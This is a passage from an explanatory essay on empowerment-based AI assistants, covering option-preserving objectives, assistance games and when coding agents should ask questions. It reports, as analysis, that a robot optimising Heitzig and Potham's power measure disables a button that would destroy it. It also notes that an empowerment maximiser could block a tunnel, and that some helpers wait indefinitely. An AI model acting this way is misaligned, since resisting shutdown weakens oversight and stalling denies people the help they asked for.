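Some goals are in places with few options. Suppose a person stands against the wall of a large hall, at the entrance to a long, narrow tunnel, and wants something at the tunnel's far end. As in the maze of Salge and colleagues, the person can step in four directions or stay put, and the assistant looks five steps ahead. From the entrance, the person can reach 41 squares (36 in the hall and 5 in the tunnel), or 5.36 bits. From the far end of the tunnel, they can reach only 6 squares, or 2.58 bits.

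An assistant that steers the person's wheelchair would lose 2.78 bits by taking them where they want to go. An assistant that moves heavy blocks could keep the score up by blocking the tunnel. The person at the entrance would still have 5.17 bits, a loss of only 0.19. If the assistant adds up the person's empowerment over time and expects them to walk in and stay there, it would score higher by blocking the tunnel. Before the person came near, the same assistant would have had reason to clear the tunnel, since an open tunnel adds a few squares to the count.

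*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* describes a family that decides to have a child. This is a more serious case than the person in the tunnel, because the family can't reverse its decision. An assistant that measured the family's options by counting the holiday destinations open to them would count the child as a loss.

A child may also bring new possibilities, so whether a count of options favours having one depends on what the designer chose to count and how far ahead the assistant looks. The family probably has fewer options over one summer but may have more over twenty years. Neither count includes whether they want a child, so a count that favoured children would be just as wrong for a couple who don't want any.

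Postponing the decision also keeps both possibilities open, as waiting does in the two-meal example. An undecided couple may value that, but for a couple who have decided, each year of waiting is a loss, and waiting too long removes the option they wanted. An assistant that counted options would register the problem only when that option was about to disappear.

### Whether actual behaviour reveals enough

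One reply is that these objections apply to potential empowerment but not to effective empowerment, because people's behaviour reflects their goals. This reply does answer the switchboard objection. Someone who wants to get into a room never touches the switches, so enabling the switches gives that person no effective empowerment, while unlocking the rooms gives 2 bits. An assistant that had watched people with different goals use the building would learn to unlock the rooms.

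Effective empowerment also partly works in the two-meal example. Suppose the person's choice determines which meal they get, as long as the helper hasn't started one. As with the cook who reaches for oats or yoghurt, the person's effective empowerment falls from 1 bit to zero as their choice becomes more predictable, so the helper has less reason to wait.

Combined with a penalty for delay, this would give the helper a point at which to stop waiting. The helper might value one bit at 4, which is what the second meal is worth to the person at even odds, and lose 1 for each round of delay. It would then stop when the probability of a parfait reaches about 0.96, which is later than 0.875 but much better than never stopping.

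For this to work, the assistant has to predict the person's behaviour from everything that has happened so far. Someone who has parfaits on half of all mornings is unpredictable on average, but quite predictable once they have asked for one that morning. The theory in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* takes the whole history into account. An assistant that looks only at the current state of the kitchen might miss the request and keep treating the person as undecided.

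A bigger problem is that once the helper stops waiting, the score gives it no reason to make the parfait instead of the oatmeal, even though the parfait now has a 96% chance of being right. After the helper starts either meal, the person can no longer affect the outcome, so effective empowerment is zero in both cases. The helper therefore uses what it knows about the person to decide when to act, but not which meal to make.

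A related problem is that effective empowerment can give low scores to people who are good at getting what they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that someone who pursues a given goal in a completely predictable way generates no influence beyond what reveals the goal. If the goal is already known, they generate none (last row of the table) and would score higher by behaving at random. An assistant can therefore use effective empowerment to learn which parts of the world people care about, as long as their goals vary, but it is a poor measure of whether the assistant is helping a particular person whose goal it knows.

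### Goals that lead to more options

Another reply is that finishing one thing usually lets people start the next. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* argues that empowerment is useful because it helps people "quickly reach states where they have many choices". A programmer who no longer has to type the predictable parts of a program gets to the design decisions sooner. The robot that Heitzig and Potham trained to fetch a key and unlock a door gave the person more places to go, including the one they wanted.

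Breakfast can work like this too. Suppose the helper can cook either of two meals, and if it starts now, the person will have time afterwards for any one of eight errands. If the helper looks far enough ahead to count combinations of a meal and an errand, starting a meal now leaves eight combinations. Waiting keeps both meals possible but leaves less time for errands. If the person could still do any one of five errands, waiting leaves ten combinations, so the helper waits. If the person could do any one of only three, waiting leaves six, so the helper starts cooking.

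The helper now has a reason to act, but it comes from the errands, and the threshold is the same whether or not the helper knows which meal the person wants. It might start cooking too early, at a belief of 0.5, because the errands are about to run out, yet it would still wait when certain if more than four errands remained. The helper also can't use the errands to work out which meal the person wants. If eating a parfait on the train left the person time for more errands, the helper would make a parfait even for someone who had asked for oatmeal.

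The reply therefore succeeds when progress towards the person's goal is also progress towards many other goals, as with the locked door or the fruit that both dishes need. It fails when the goals need different things from the assistant, or when the goal is at the end of the tunnel.

### Assistants that wait for an order

The strongest reply is that the count at the start of this section assumes the helper will eventually cook. It gives the person one bit before cooking starts because they could still get either meal, but they can't get either if the helper plans to wait forever. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate empowerment for a given plan of the robot's. On that basis, a helper that never cooks leaves the person with zero bits, while one that waits for an order and then follows it gives them one. So an assistant that takes its own future behaviour into account does have a reason to commit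 once the person tells it to.

The robot in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* eventually obeys commands for this reason, without needing a belief about what the person wants. According to the paper, a robot that maximises ordinary empowerment and discounts later influence would obey immediately.

This answers the charge that such assistants can never commit, but responding to orders isn't enough if the assistant maximises ordinary empowerment. A helper that makes oatmeal when someone orders a parfait, and a parfait when they order oatmeal, also gives the person one bit of empowerment. The building with the mixed-up doors has the same problem. The objective in *A Fair Objective* avoids it by measuring whether people who pursue a goal attain it, which requires a model of how people with each goal behave.

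The other limitation is that only an order makes the robot commit. Even if it could already tell what the person wanted, for example because they have the same breakfast every weekday, it would still wait for the order. In the paper's confirmation example, asking once and then obeying gives the person an outcome worth 0.964 on average, while a robot that knew the goal could act at once and give them 1.

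A loss of less than 4% seems acceptable if people can give orders quickly and reliably, especially since they may prefer to give the order themselves. If each step of delay reduced the value by 10% instead of 1%, the robot should obey the first order without asking for confirmation, and the person would get 0.81 on average. For someone who finds giving orders slow and tiring, such as a person who operates a robot arm because they can't use their own, an assistant that acts on what it already knows could be worth much more.

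## Adding a point of commitment to the objective

An assistant whose objective only counts the person's options has no reason to act once it knows the goal, or to prefer the right meal to the wrong one. To address this, some researchers change the objective so that the assistant commits by itself, and others leave the last step to the person.

### A bonus for keeping options open

The simplest method is to reward the assistant for finishing the task as well as for keeping options open, as Du and colleagues did with their Lunar Lander copilot. In the two-meal example, suppose the helper gets a bonus of $\lambda$ for every round in which both meals are still possible, on top of what the meal is worth to the person. If the helper knows the goal, starting now is worth 10 and waiting one round is worth $9 + \lambda$. It therefore waits whenever $\lambda$ is above 1, the value lost by waiting one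 round. The comparison is the same in every later round, so the helper keeps waiting and the person never gets a meal.

A smaller bonus does less harm. If one round of waiting would reveal the goal, the helper starts the likelier meal once its belief reaches $1 - (1-\lambda)/8$. This threshold is 0.9375 with $\lambda = 0.5$, compared with 0.875 with $\lambda = 0$. The helper is a little too cautious, but it still commits, and it makes the right meal because the task reward depends on the goal.

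Choosing $\lambda$ is difficult because it has to be smaller than what the person loses by waiting. A bonus of 0.5 works for a cook who loses 1 per round, but if the same cook loses only 0.4 per round on a quiet Sunday, the helper never starts. Du and colleagues tested values from 0.00001 to 10 on simulated players and settled on 0.001. Such trial and error is feasible in a video game, but few people would tolerate that many failed attempts at helping them cook.

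A designer could make the bonus shrink over time so that the wait always ends. But if the bonus starts at 4 and halves every round, a helper that already knows the goal still waits two rounds before the bonus falls to the delay cost. The person loses 2 without any benefit, and the length of the wait depends on how fast the bonus shrinks instead of on what the helper knows.

Options could also be used as a constraint. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* mentions a rule that a person's long-term power must never fall, and warns that it may be impossible to satisfy. If the rule were applied to a simple count of options, it would forbid the helper from starting either meal.

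### Weighting options by belief

The helper could instead value each option in proportion to its belief that the person wants it. Waiting keeps both meals possible, which is worth $\lambda p + \lambda(1-p) = \lambda$. Starting the likelier meal keeps only that one, which is worth $\lambda p$. The bonus for waiting is the difference, $\lambda(1-p)$, and it disappears at certainty. Counting the bonus for the current round only, waiting is better when

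$$8(1-p) + \lambda(1-p) > 1,$$

so the helper commits at

$$p = 1 - \frac{1}{8+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 8$, the threshold is 0.9375, and with $\lambda = 92$ it is 0.99. A larger bonus makes the helper hedge for longer, but no bonus raises the threshold to 1, so a helper that learns the goal always stops hedging.

A fixed bonus of 0.5 and a belief-weighted bonus of 8 give the same threshold when the delay cost is 1, but they behave differently at other delay costs.

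| Delay cost per round | Best threshold for the person | Fixed bonus of 0.5 | Belief-weighted bonus of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.95 | never commits | 0.975 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.9375 | 0.9375 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.8125 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.75 |

The fixed bonus gives a threshold closer to the best one when the penalty for delay is large, but it fails completely when the penalty is small. The belief-weighted bonus never fails in that way, though it is always somewhat too cautious. It makes the helper act as though a wrong start lost $8 + \lambda$ instead of 8. This is reasonable if the designer suspects that the helper underestimates the harm from mistakes. Otherwise the person waits longer than they would choose to, but loses little by it. With a delay penalty of 1 and $\lambda = 8$, the worst case is a belief just under 0.9375, where the helper waits for a result worth 9 when starting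 would have been worth 9.5.

This method depends on the belief continuing to rise. Suppose it has settled at 0.8 and the helper has nothing more to learn. If the helper gets the bonus in every round, it gains $8 \times 0.2 = 1.6$ by waiting, which is more than it loses from the delay, so it waits forever. The designer can prevent this by subtracting $\lambda$ once, as an extra penalty for a wrong start, instead of adding a bonus every round. The threshold is the same when one more round would reveal the goal, but the helper no longer gains from waiting when it learns nothing.

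A cap on the belief can cause the same problem. With the 0.95 cap from *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, the helper would never reach its threshold if $\lambda$ were above 12.

### Switching between two methods

Du and colleagues proposed combining goal inference with option preservation but left the details to future work. One approach, suggested by their grid experiment, is to infer the goal first and switch to empowerment if the person gets stuck beside a misplaced block.

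With a switch of this kind, trials that would have failed would instead succeed but take longer. When the person was in the centre and the list of candidate goals was wrong, goal inference succeeded in 55% of trials, and those successes took 3.3 steps on average. If the assistant switched to empowerment whenever the person had stood still for ten steps, and each rescued trial took 15 steps in all, it would always succeed, averaging 8.6 steps when the list was wrong and 2.57 when it was right. Maximising empowerment throughout took 4.8 steps, so the switching assistant would be faster on average if the list was wrong less than 37% of the time.

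It is less clear what should trigger the switch. Low confidence is a natural trigger, but the assistant can also be confident when its list omits the true goal. When the person wanted soup, which wasn't on the list, the helper that waited for a lead of two signals became 94% sure that they wanted a different meal. The assistant therefore also needs to check whether any of its candidate goals explains what the person is doing.

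Suppose someone who wants one of the two meals signals it correctly 80% of the time, while someone who wants soup signals each meal half the time. Ten signals split five and five are then about nine times as likely to come from the person who wants soup, which is strong evidence but may come too late. An assistant that commits when one meal leads by two signals may start cooking after three signals for one meal and one for the other, a pattern only 1.15 times as likely from the person who wants soup. The assistant should therefore keep checking after it commits, while it can still undo some of what it did.

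The trigger should also depend on how easily the assistant could undo its next step. Du and colleagues recommend goal-agnostic help when assisting with the wrong goal would be too risky.

If the assistant uses the same threshold for committing and for returning to hedging, it can flip back and forth. With a threshold of 0.875 and signals that are right 80% of the time, two signals for the same meal raise the belief from 0.5 to 0.94, so the assistant commits. One contrary signal then lowers the belief to 0.8, so it goes back to hedging. If it returned to hedging only below 0.7, that would take two contrary signals.

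*Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) reports that without smoothing its belief about the person's intention over time, a robot often switched to wrong guesses, especially at the start of a task. Smoothing made the guesses steadier, but it also made the robot's confidence a less accurate guide to how often it was right, and it could delay the robot's response when the person did change their intention.

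Nobody seems to have published a test of an assistant that switches between goal inference and empowerment. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* comes closest. Its robot stops helping when the person's steering fits none of the candidate goals, but it hands control back to the person instead of trying to preserve their options. The user study tested the whole system and did not test this rule separately.

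*NOPA* (2023) describes a household helper that, in one example, stays idle until it is confident of the goal and then acts at once. It also reports that a helper based on empowerment saved people little time, and takes this as evidence that effective help requires goal inference. This leaves open whether empowerment is more useful than idling while the goal is uncertain, which is the comparison that matters for a switching assistant.

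### Letting the person fix what the assistant will do

An assistant can also let the person decide when it stops keeping options open. Heitzig and Potham describe a robot that offers the person buttons, and pressing one commits the robot to a particular course of action. The robot offers them because doing so increases the person's power, as Heitzig and Potham measure it.

That measure squares the person's chance of attaining each candidate goal, adds up the squares and takes the logarithm. Each step of delay multiplies the chance by a discount factor slightly below 1. The robot estimates the chances from a model of how people pursue each goal, including the mistakes they make.

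*A Fair Objective* derives this form from conditions that a measure of power should satisfy. Renaming the goals, or adding one that the person can't reach, should not change the measure. Power over two unrelated parts of life should equal the sum of the power over each. Reliable access to a few goals should score higher than unreliable access to many, which requires an exponent above 1. The paper argues that 2 is a natural choice.

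Heitzig and Potham give the example of a robot that can do task A or task B for someone who wants one of them. It can do a task straight away, or wait for the person to press one of two buttons. It can also label the buttons first, which commits it to doing A if the person presses one and B if they press the other. The table leaves out the small discount for waiting.

| What the robot does | Chance of getting A, if wanted | Chance of getting B, if wanted | Power in bits |
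|---|---|---|---|
| Does A without waiting | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Responds to unlabelled buttons | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Labels the buttons, and the person presses the right one 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| Labels the buttons, and the person always presses the right one | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Unlabelled buttons score worst, even if the robot has a firm plan for how to respond to each. In the robot's model, the person expects the worst action that the robot hasn't ruled out. Either button might lead to the wrong task, so the person picks at random. Heitzig and Potham assume this pessimism to give the robot a reason to rule actions out in advance, and don't claim that real people are this pessimistic.

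Labelling the buttons beats doing A if the person presses the right one more than about 71% of the time. By this measure, a less reliable person would have more power if the robot chose for them, which is an odd use of the word "power".

*A Fair Objective* reaches a similar result without the pessimism. It assumes only that the person thinks any action the robot hasn't ruled out is possible. If the person is perfectly rational and doesn't mind whether the robot commits itself, the robot never lowers its score, and usually raises it, by committing at the start to its best plan. A robot that maximises ordinary empowerment has no such reason to commit, because empowerment does not depend on whether the person knows what the buttons do.

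A real robot can't fit its whole plan on a label, so it has to decide which few plans to offer. Heitzig and Potham suggest sorting the candidate goals into as many groups as there are buttons. The robot then finds the best plan for each group and moves each goal to the group whose plan serves it best, repeating these two steps until the groups stop changing. In a kitchen, this might produce one button for warm breakfasts and one for cold ones.

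The measure may still score narrower buttons higher. Suppose there are four dishes and two buttons. If each button covers two dishes and the robot guesses between them, the person gets the dish they want half the time, and the sum is $4 \times 0.25 = 1$, or zero bits. If each button gives one particular dish, the sum is 2, or one bit, but someone who wants either of the other dishes gets nothing. The robot also cannot pick the two most popular dishes, because it has no estimate of which goals are likely.

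The result also depends on how the designer divides up the goals. If the list has three kinds of parfait and one kind of oatmeal, a robot that can stock ingredients either for all three parfaits or for one parfait and the oatmeal scores higher by choosing the three parfaits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that this measure, or any other they analyse, is a safe objective by itself. They also mention that an assistant could exploit the choice of candidate goals.

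Small errors in accounting for delay can also matter. In the confirmation example, Heitzig and Potham calculated in 2025 that the robot should ask twice before obeying, but *A Fair Objective* finds that it should ask once. The 2025 formula left out the delay from the final, successful round of questions, which made an extra question look better than it was.

The same objective can also lead the robot to disable a button. In an example with one button that pauses the robot and another that destroys it, the robot usually keeps the first and disables the second, because its destruction would permanently end the help that the person's power depends on. So a robot that binds itself to obey some commands may also prevent others from reaching it.

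Heitzig and Potham have analysed these commitments only on paper. Their grid experiment, in which a robot unlocked a door, did not involve any.

*A Fair Objective* suggests replacing the sum over goals with an average weighted by the robot's belief, so that the robot can act without a button press. Suppose the robot can start the likelier meal now, or wait one round for an order and obey it. Starting now gives a weighted average of $p$, the robot's belief that the person wants the likelier meal, because the person gets that meal immediately and never gets the other. If the discount is 0.9, waiting gives $0.9^2 = 0.81$ whichever meal they want. The robot starts without an order once $p$ is above 0.81. Without the weighting, it would compare a sum of 1 for starting now with a sum of 1.62 for waiting, and would always wait.

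Weighting by belief also fixes the problem with the parfaits, because dividing one goal into three divides its probability as well. The robot falls somewhere between one that only preserves power and one that only pursues the person's goal, depending on how quickly the belief sharpens. The paper proposes this as a middle ground but doesn't analyse or test it.

### Assistance games

An assistance game needs no bonus for options. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced these games in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The measure of success that the two players share is a reward $R$, which depends on the person's goal $\theta$. Together they try to maximise

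$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right],$$

where $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are the person's and the assistant's actions. In the two-meal example, this gives the belief-weighted helper with $\lambda$ set to zero, which commits at 0.875. If the cook enjoys having a second dish available, that enjoyment belongs in $R$. The assistant then has to learn how large it is, whereas a designer who adds a bonus has to guess.

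The assistant still hedges when hedging raises the expected reward. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares two ways of acting on the same belief. One takes the action with the lowest expected cost over all the goals. The other picks a goal at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts for that one. When the quickest plan for the most likely goal would have put another likely goal out of reach, the first method avoided that plan, although its objective didn't include keeping options open. In one problem where the belief was wrong, the first method failed, while picking goals at random sometimes helped the person by luck.

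The difficulty is in solving the game. A full solution has to consider every belief the assistant might reach, and also that the person may choose actions in order to inform it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac showed in July 2026 that for some games this is easy, because a single action by the person settles the goal. Their robot interprets that action in four steps:

1. It imagines a person who works alone and picks at random between equally good moves.
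2. It works out how a robot that expected such a person would respond to each move, allowing for some random mistakes.
3. It works out which move a person with each goal would choose if they anticipated that robot.
4. It interprets the real person's move as if they had reasoned as in step 3.

In the block example, suppose the robot starts with a probability of 1/5 for the square. If someone who wants the L builds upwards, the imagined robot in step 2 responds correctly about 88% of the time, compared with 66% if they build sideways. That person therefore builds upwards, so the robot can take a sideways block to mean the square.

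The result holds if the best moves for each goal differ from the best moves for every other goal, and if signalling does not make the outcome worse. The two players can then do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. No strategy can do better, so this one is optimal. The approximation that the robot will know the goal after one step caused mistakes in the robots that used hindsight optimisation, but it is exactly right here.

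The first condition is demanding because it requires the person to have at least as many moves as there are goals. Two kinds of block placement, for example, can't distinguish three shapes. When one move is best for several goals, the robot can narrow down the person's goal but not identify it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave that case to future work.

People may also not signal the way the robot expects. If those who want the L build sideways half the time, the robot will give them a square whenever they do. With a starting belief of 1/5 in the square, it will build the wrong shape 40% of the time. A robot that expects people to pick at random would always build the L and be wrong only 20% of the time. The new method is better if people who want the L build upwards more than 75% of the time.

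Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot gives people more control whether or not its model of them is accurate, because a person can always get the shape they want by making the right move. This is an advantage over a robot that builds the L regardless of what the person does. But a person can use that control only if they know how the robot will interpret each move. They might learn this after a few wrong shapes, or the robot could tell them, much as Heitzig and Potham's robot labels its buttons.

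Learning such a code together is possible but slow. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who play the same game many times while the person's preferences change. The assistant sees only what the person does and how well each round turned out. The paper gives the first efficient methods with a proven guarantee. Under these methods, the pair's average score eventually reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have scored.

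They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. This limit applies to the hardest games, so an assistant may do much better in an ordinary kitchen.

The average shortfall from the guaranteed level shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the fourth root of the number of breakfasts, so halving it takes about 16 times as many. If the person and the assistant agree in advance on a code that links the person's actions to the assistant's strategies, halving it takes only about four times as many. The guarantee also requires the person to follow a particular learning method, and few cooks will do that.

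*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that an assistance game represents doubt about which reward a person has, but assumes that they have one. If some values can't be compared on a single scale, there is no true reward for the assistant to find, and its growing confidence is misplaced. The objection matters little for a cook who wants a parfait, since the assistant only needs to know which dish to make. It matters more for someone torn between a career and a family, because watching them longer may not reveal a preference they haven't yet formed.

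## Asking the person, acting, or leaving the decision to them

An assistant that uses language can ask which dish the person wants, whereas learning a code of signals may take the two of them many breakfasts. The assistant can also act on its best guess, or do the predictable part of the task and leave the next decision to the person. Most experiments on this choice involve software, because programmers already work with such assistants every day.

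### The price of a question

A question buys information, and the person pays for it by stopping, reading and replying. In the two-meal example, suppose a question costs the person $q$ in total and always gets a true answer, so asking is worth $10 - q$. Starting the likelier meal is worth $2 + 8p$, and waiting a round for one signal that is right 80% of the time is worth 7.4 at even odds. Asking is better than both guessing and waiting when

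$$q < 8(1-p) \quad\text{and}\quad q < 2.6.$$

Asking is worthwhile if it lowers the payoff by no more than 2.6 at a belief of 0.6, or 0.8 at a belief of 0.9. If the person would reveal the goal within a round anyway, waiting is worth 9, so asking must also lower the payoff by less than 1.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives language models a rule of this kind. The model estimates how likely each possible intention is and simulates the answers to several candidate questions. It then asks the best question if the expected gain exceeds the penalty for asking. One test was a guessing game in which identifying an animal earned 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10. At the three lowest of five penalties, the rule scored higher than asking a fixed number of questions or asking until a fixed confidence threshold was reached, even when the number or threshold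 was the best one for that penalty. At the highest penalty, never asking scored 0 and the rule scored −0.96. With accurate estimates, the model would have stopped asking, so it probably overestimated how much its questions would help.

A question is also worth less when mistakes are easy to correct. If the cook can stop a wrong start early enough that it loses 2 instead of 8, the answer is worth 1 at even odds instead of 4. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that takes such corrections into account. In one test, simulated users asked ambiguous questions and could correct a wrong answer. The assistant asked fewer clarifying questions than when its first answer was final, and it needed fewer questions and corrections in total than any other method tested.

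In a second test, the assistant planned meals for simulated users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% to 59% of these preferences, about 6 percentage points more than an assistant that always asked. A model trained to ask good questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions.

Sometimes the assistant can find the answer without asking the person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent that can search old records, ask, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. The model has separate penalties for interrupting the person, for the reply, and for delay.

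Suppose the records contain the answer half the time, and the person is free to reply half the time. With the costs in the example, an agent with no other work should search the records first and ask only if the search fails, so the person has to answer half the time. An agent with one more step of independent work should ask at once and do that step while the person replies. If the person is busy, it should search, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. The person then answers three times in four, but the total cost is slightly lower than searching first (3.55 instead of 3.60). So a kitchen robot should ask about the dish while it still has fruit to cut, because it can keep cutting while the cook replies.

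### Writing the predictable part and stopping

For a small decision, answering a question can take as long as making the decision oneself. Empower, the method in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, does without questions. It trains an assistant that suggests code while a programmer types, in four steps:

1. Take an existing program and cut it at a random point.
2. Have a language model estimate the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) that follows the cut, given the text before it.
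3. Multiply these probabilities together, one token at a time, and keep the longest stretch of text for which the product stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write that stretch after the cut and then stop.

In symbols, if $\ell_{1:n}$ is the text before the cut and $\hat\pi$ is the model's probability, the stretch has the largest length $i$ for which

$$-\log_2 \hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta,$$

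so the threshold is $2^{-\eta}$.

Suppose a programmer has typed "for i", and the next three tokens ("in", "range" and an opening bracket) have probabilities of 0.98, 0.92 and 0.95. Their product is 0.86. The token after the bracket sets how many times the loop runs. If its probability is 0.3, the product falls to 0.26. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to write everything up to the bracket and leave the number to the programmer.

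The idea is that people have little influence over a program while they type its predictable parts, so they lose little if the assistant types those parts for them. More precisely, the effective empowerment of typing the next token can't exceed that token's entropy. But this is only an upper limit, so unpredictable text may not matter much either. For example, a variable's name can be hard to guess but make no difference to what the program does, and the assistant would still stop and leave the name to the person.

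The researchers first tested Empower on 554 programming problems, with another language model playing the programmer. This simulated programmer accepted or rejected each suggestion and then added up to ten tokens of its own. It solved more problems with Empower than with any alternative, including assistants trained to make suggestions of a fixed length. With the smallest assistant model, its success rate using Empower was more than double its rate using the best alternative.

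Empower also scored highest on a measure that accounted for the programmer's attention, where a correct program lost about 1% of its value for every 100 tokens the programmer read and 5% for every 100 they wrote. The model that simulated the programmer had also written the programs Empower was trained on, which probably made it easier to predict than another model would be. But Empower also did best when a different model simulated the programmer.

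In the 18-person study, each participant worked on a Python problem for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. Both assistants used the same underlying model, but the baseline had no extra training and stopped after 20 tokens. Fourteen participants (78%) preferred Empower.

| Per participant | Empower | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
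| Suggestions made | 208 | 333 | 38% fewer |
| Share accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% | 31% higher |
| Suggestions accepted | about 17 | about 21 | about 18% fewer |
| Suggestions not accepted | about 191 | about 312 | about 39% fewer |

The last two rows follow from the first two. People accepted slightly fewer of Empower's suggestions in total but had far fewer unwanted ones to ignore, which may be the main reason they liked it. Eleven of the 18 also found its suggestions more relevant, but a majority that small could be due to chance.

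### Whether predictable text is what the person wants

Predictable text is what people usually write at a given point, but a particular programmer may want something else. The model that estimated the probabilities was given only the code so far, not the problem the code was meant to solve. If nine in ten programmers would count upwards at some point in a program, Empower learns to count upwards for the tenth as well.

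Empower therefore acts on something like a belief about the goal, although its designers wanted to avoid goal inference. It keeps writing when every likely goal needs the same text, much as the kitchen robot cuts fruit that both dishes need. When the goals need different text, it still commits to one if that goal is likely enough, and it uses the same threshold however much harm a mistake would do. A threshold of 0.8 would suit the two-meal helper if a round of delay did a fifth as much harm as a wrong start. A command that deletes files needs a much higher threshold than a closing bracket, even if both are equally predictable.

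In a code editor, a programmer usually needs little more than a glance to dismiss a wrong suggestion, so a low threshold can be reasonable. The 18 participants used a version with a threshold of only 1/16, which people in a pilot study had liked. At that threshold, the assistant in the loop example would also have suggested the number. The study therefore supports making fewer and shorter suggestions, but it is weak evidence that people want an assistant to stop at every real choice.

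Common mistakes are also predictable, and the researchers did not remove failed programs from the training data, so the assistant could learn to complete a typical bug. A programmer who reads each suggestion can catch some of these bugs. An agent that works alone for hours has nobody there to take over, so it must guess or ask when it reaches a decision.

### What coding agents gain by asking

To measure how much asking questions helps such agents, several groups removed details from software tasks and let the agent ask a simulated user for them.

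Li, Wang and colleagues' *SWE-Clar* (2026) used 100 tasks based on real freelance jobs that had each paid at least \$4,000. The agent had to ask all its questions before it started to program. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig's *Asking What Matters* (2026) allowed one round of questions about a reported software fault. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) hid three to five gaps in each task, most of which became apparent only after the agent had started work.

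| Experiment | Who asked | No questions | With questions | All details given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| Li and colleagues | GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| *Asking What Matters* | GPT-5 | 22% | 36% | 42% |
| *Asking What Matters* | Small model trained to ask | 22% | 37% | 42% |
| Trinh and colleagues, databases | Claude Opus 4.6 | near 0 | 39% | 91% |
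| Trinh and colleagues, software | Claude Opus 4.6 | near 0 | 9% | 69% |

Asking questions helped in every experiment, but much less when the agent had to notice for itself that something was missing. Li and colleagues instructed their agents to ask about critical details. The agents in HiL-Bench had to spot each gap while working, and they failed the task if even one gap remained.

Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If it had the same independent chance with each gap, it would resolve all four gaps in a typical task on 14% of attempts. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, so it would solve about 36% of tasks. That is close to the 39% in the table, so an agent can resolve most gaps and still fail most tasks.

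Missing answers don't explain all the failures. Even when given every requirement at the start, GPT-5.6 Luna failed 25% of the freelance tasks and GLM-5.3 Flash failed 29%. Agents also misunderstood some answers. Depending on the model, they later misstated 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models, completed 67% of the tasks after asking its questions.

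Asking more questions doesn't reliably help. The small model in *Asking What Matters* did about as well as GPT-5 while asking 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1. Its training had rewarded questions about details that affect success and questions that a user could plausibly answer. For example, a user can plausibly supply an error message, but few users know the order in which a program's internal parts run. Without the reward for answerable questions, the success rate fell to 24%, barely above the 22% for asking nothing. Poor questions can waste attention, and the paper suggests that they also fill the agent's working text with useless material.

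### When the answer comes too late

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, tested how long an answer stays useful. They gave agents the missing detail at a fixed point in the task, whether or not the agents would have asked for it. The next table shows the share of tool-use tasks in which agents succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

| When the detail arrived | Detail about the goal | Detail about which data to use |
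|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

The agents could still use details about the data fairly late, perhaps because they could partly work these out by exploring. Details about the goal lost most of their value by 30% of the way through, since nearly everything the agents had done by then depended on their guess about it. The samples were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the drop in the value of goal details is large.

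The same researchers let three models decide for themselves when to ask, on tasks that all lacked some detail. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through, and Claude's 50%. An agent that keeps working to put off a question may therefore ask it too late to make much use of the answer. Having other work to do is a good reason to ask early, but only if the answer wouldn't change that work.

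### Questions about requests that were already clear

An agent that always asks at the start avoids late questions, but it also questions people whose requests were clear. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of mistake by giving models either a complete description of a software fault or a version with details removed. It also varied how strongly the instructions encouraged questions.

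| Model and encouragement to ask | Asked although the request was complete | Didn't ask although details were missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, neutral | 8% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, strong | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, neutral | 0% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, moderate | 24% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, neutral | 46% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, strong | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder, any | 0% | 100% |

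Encouragement made Llama ask about nearly everything, while Qwen never asked. Only Claude Sonnet 4 made fewer mistakes of both kinds when strongly encouraged. These models are now old, and the newer coding benchmarks can't show whether current models question clear requests less often, because they remove details from every task.

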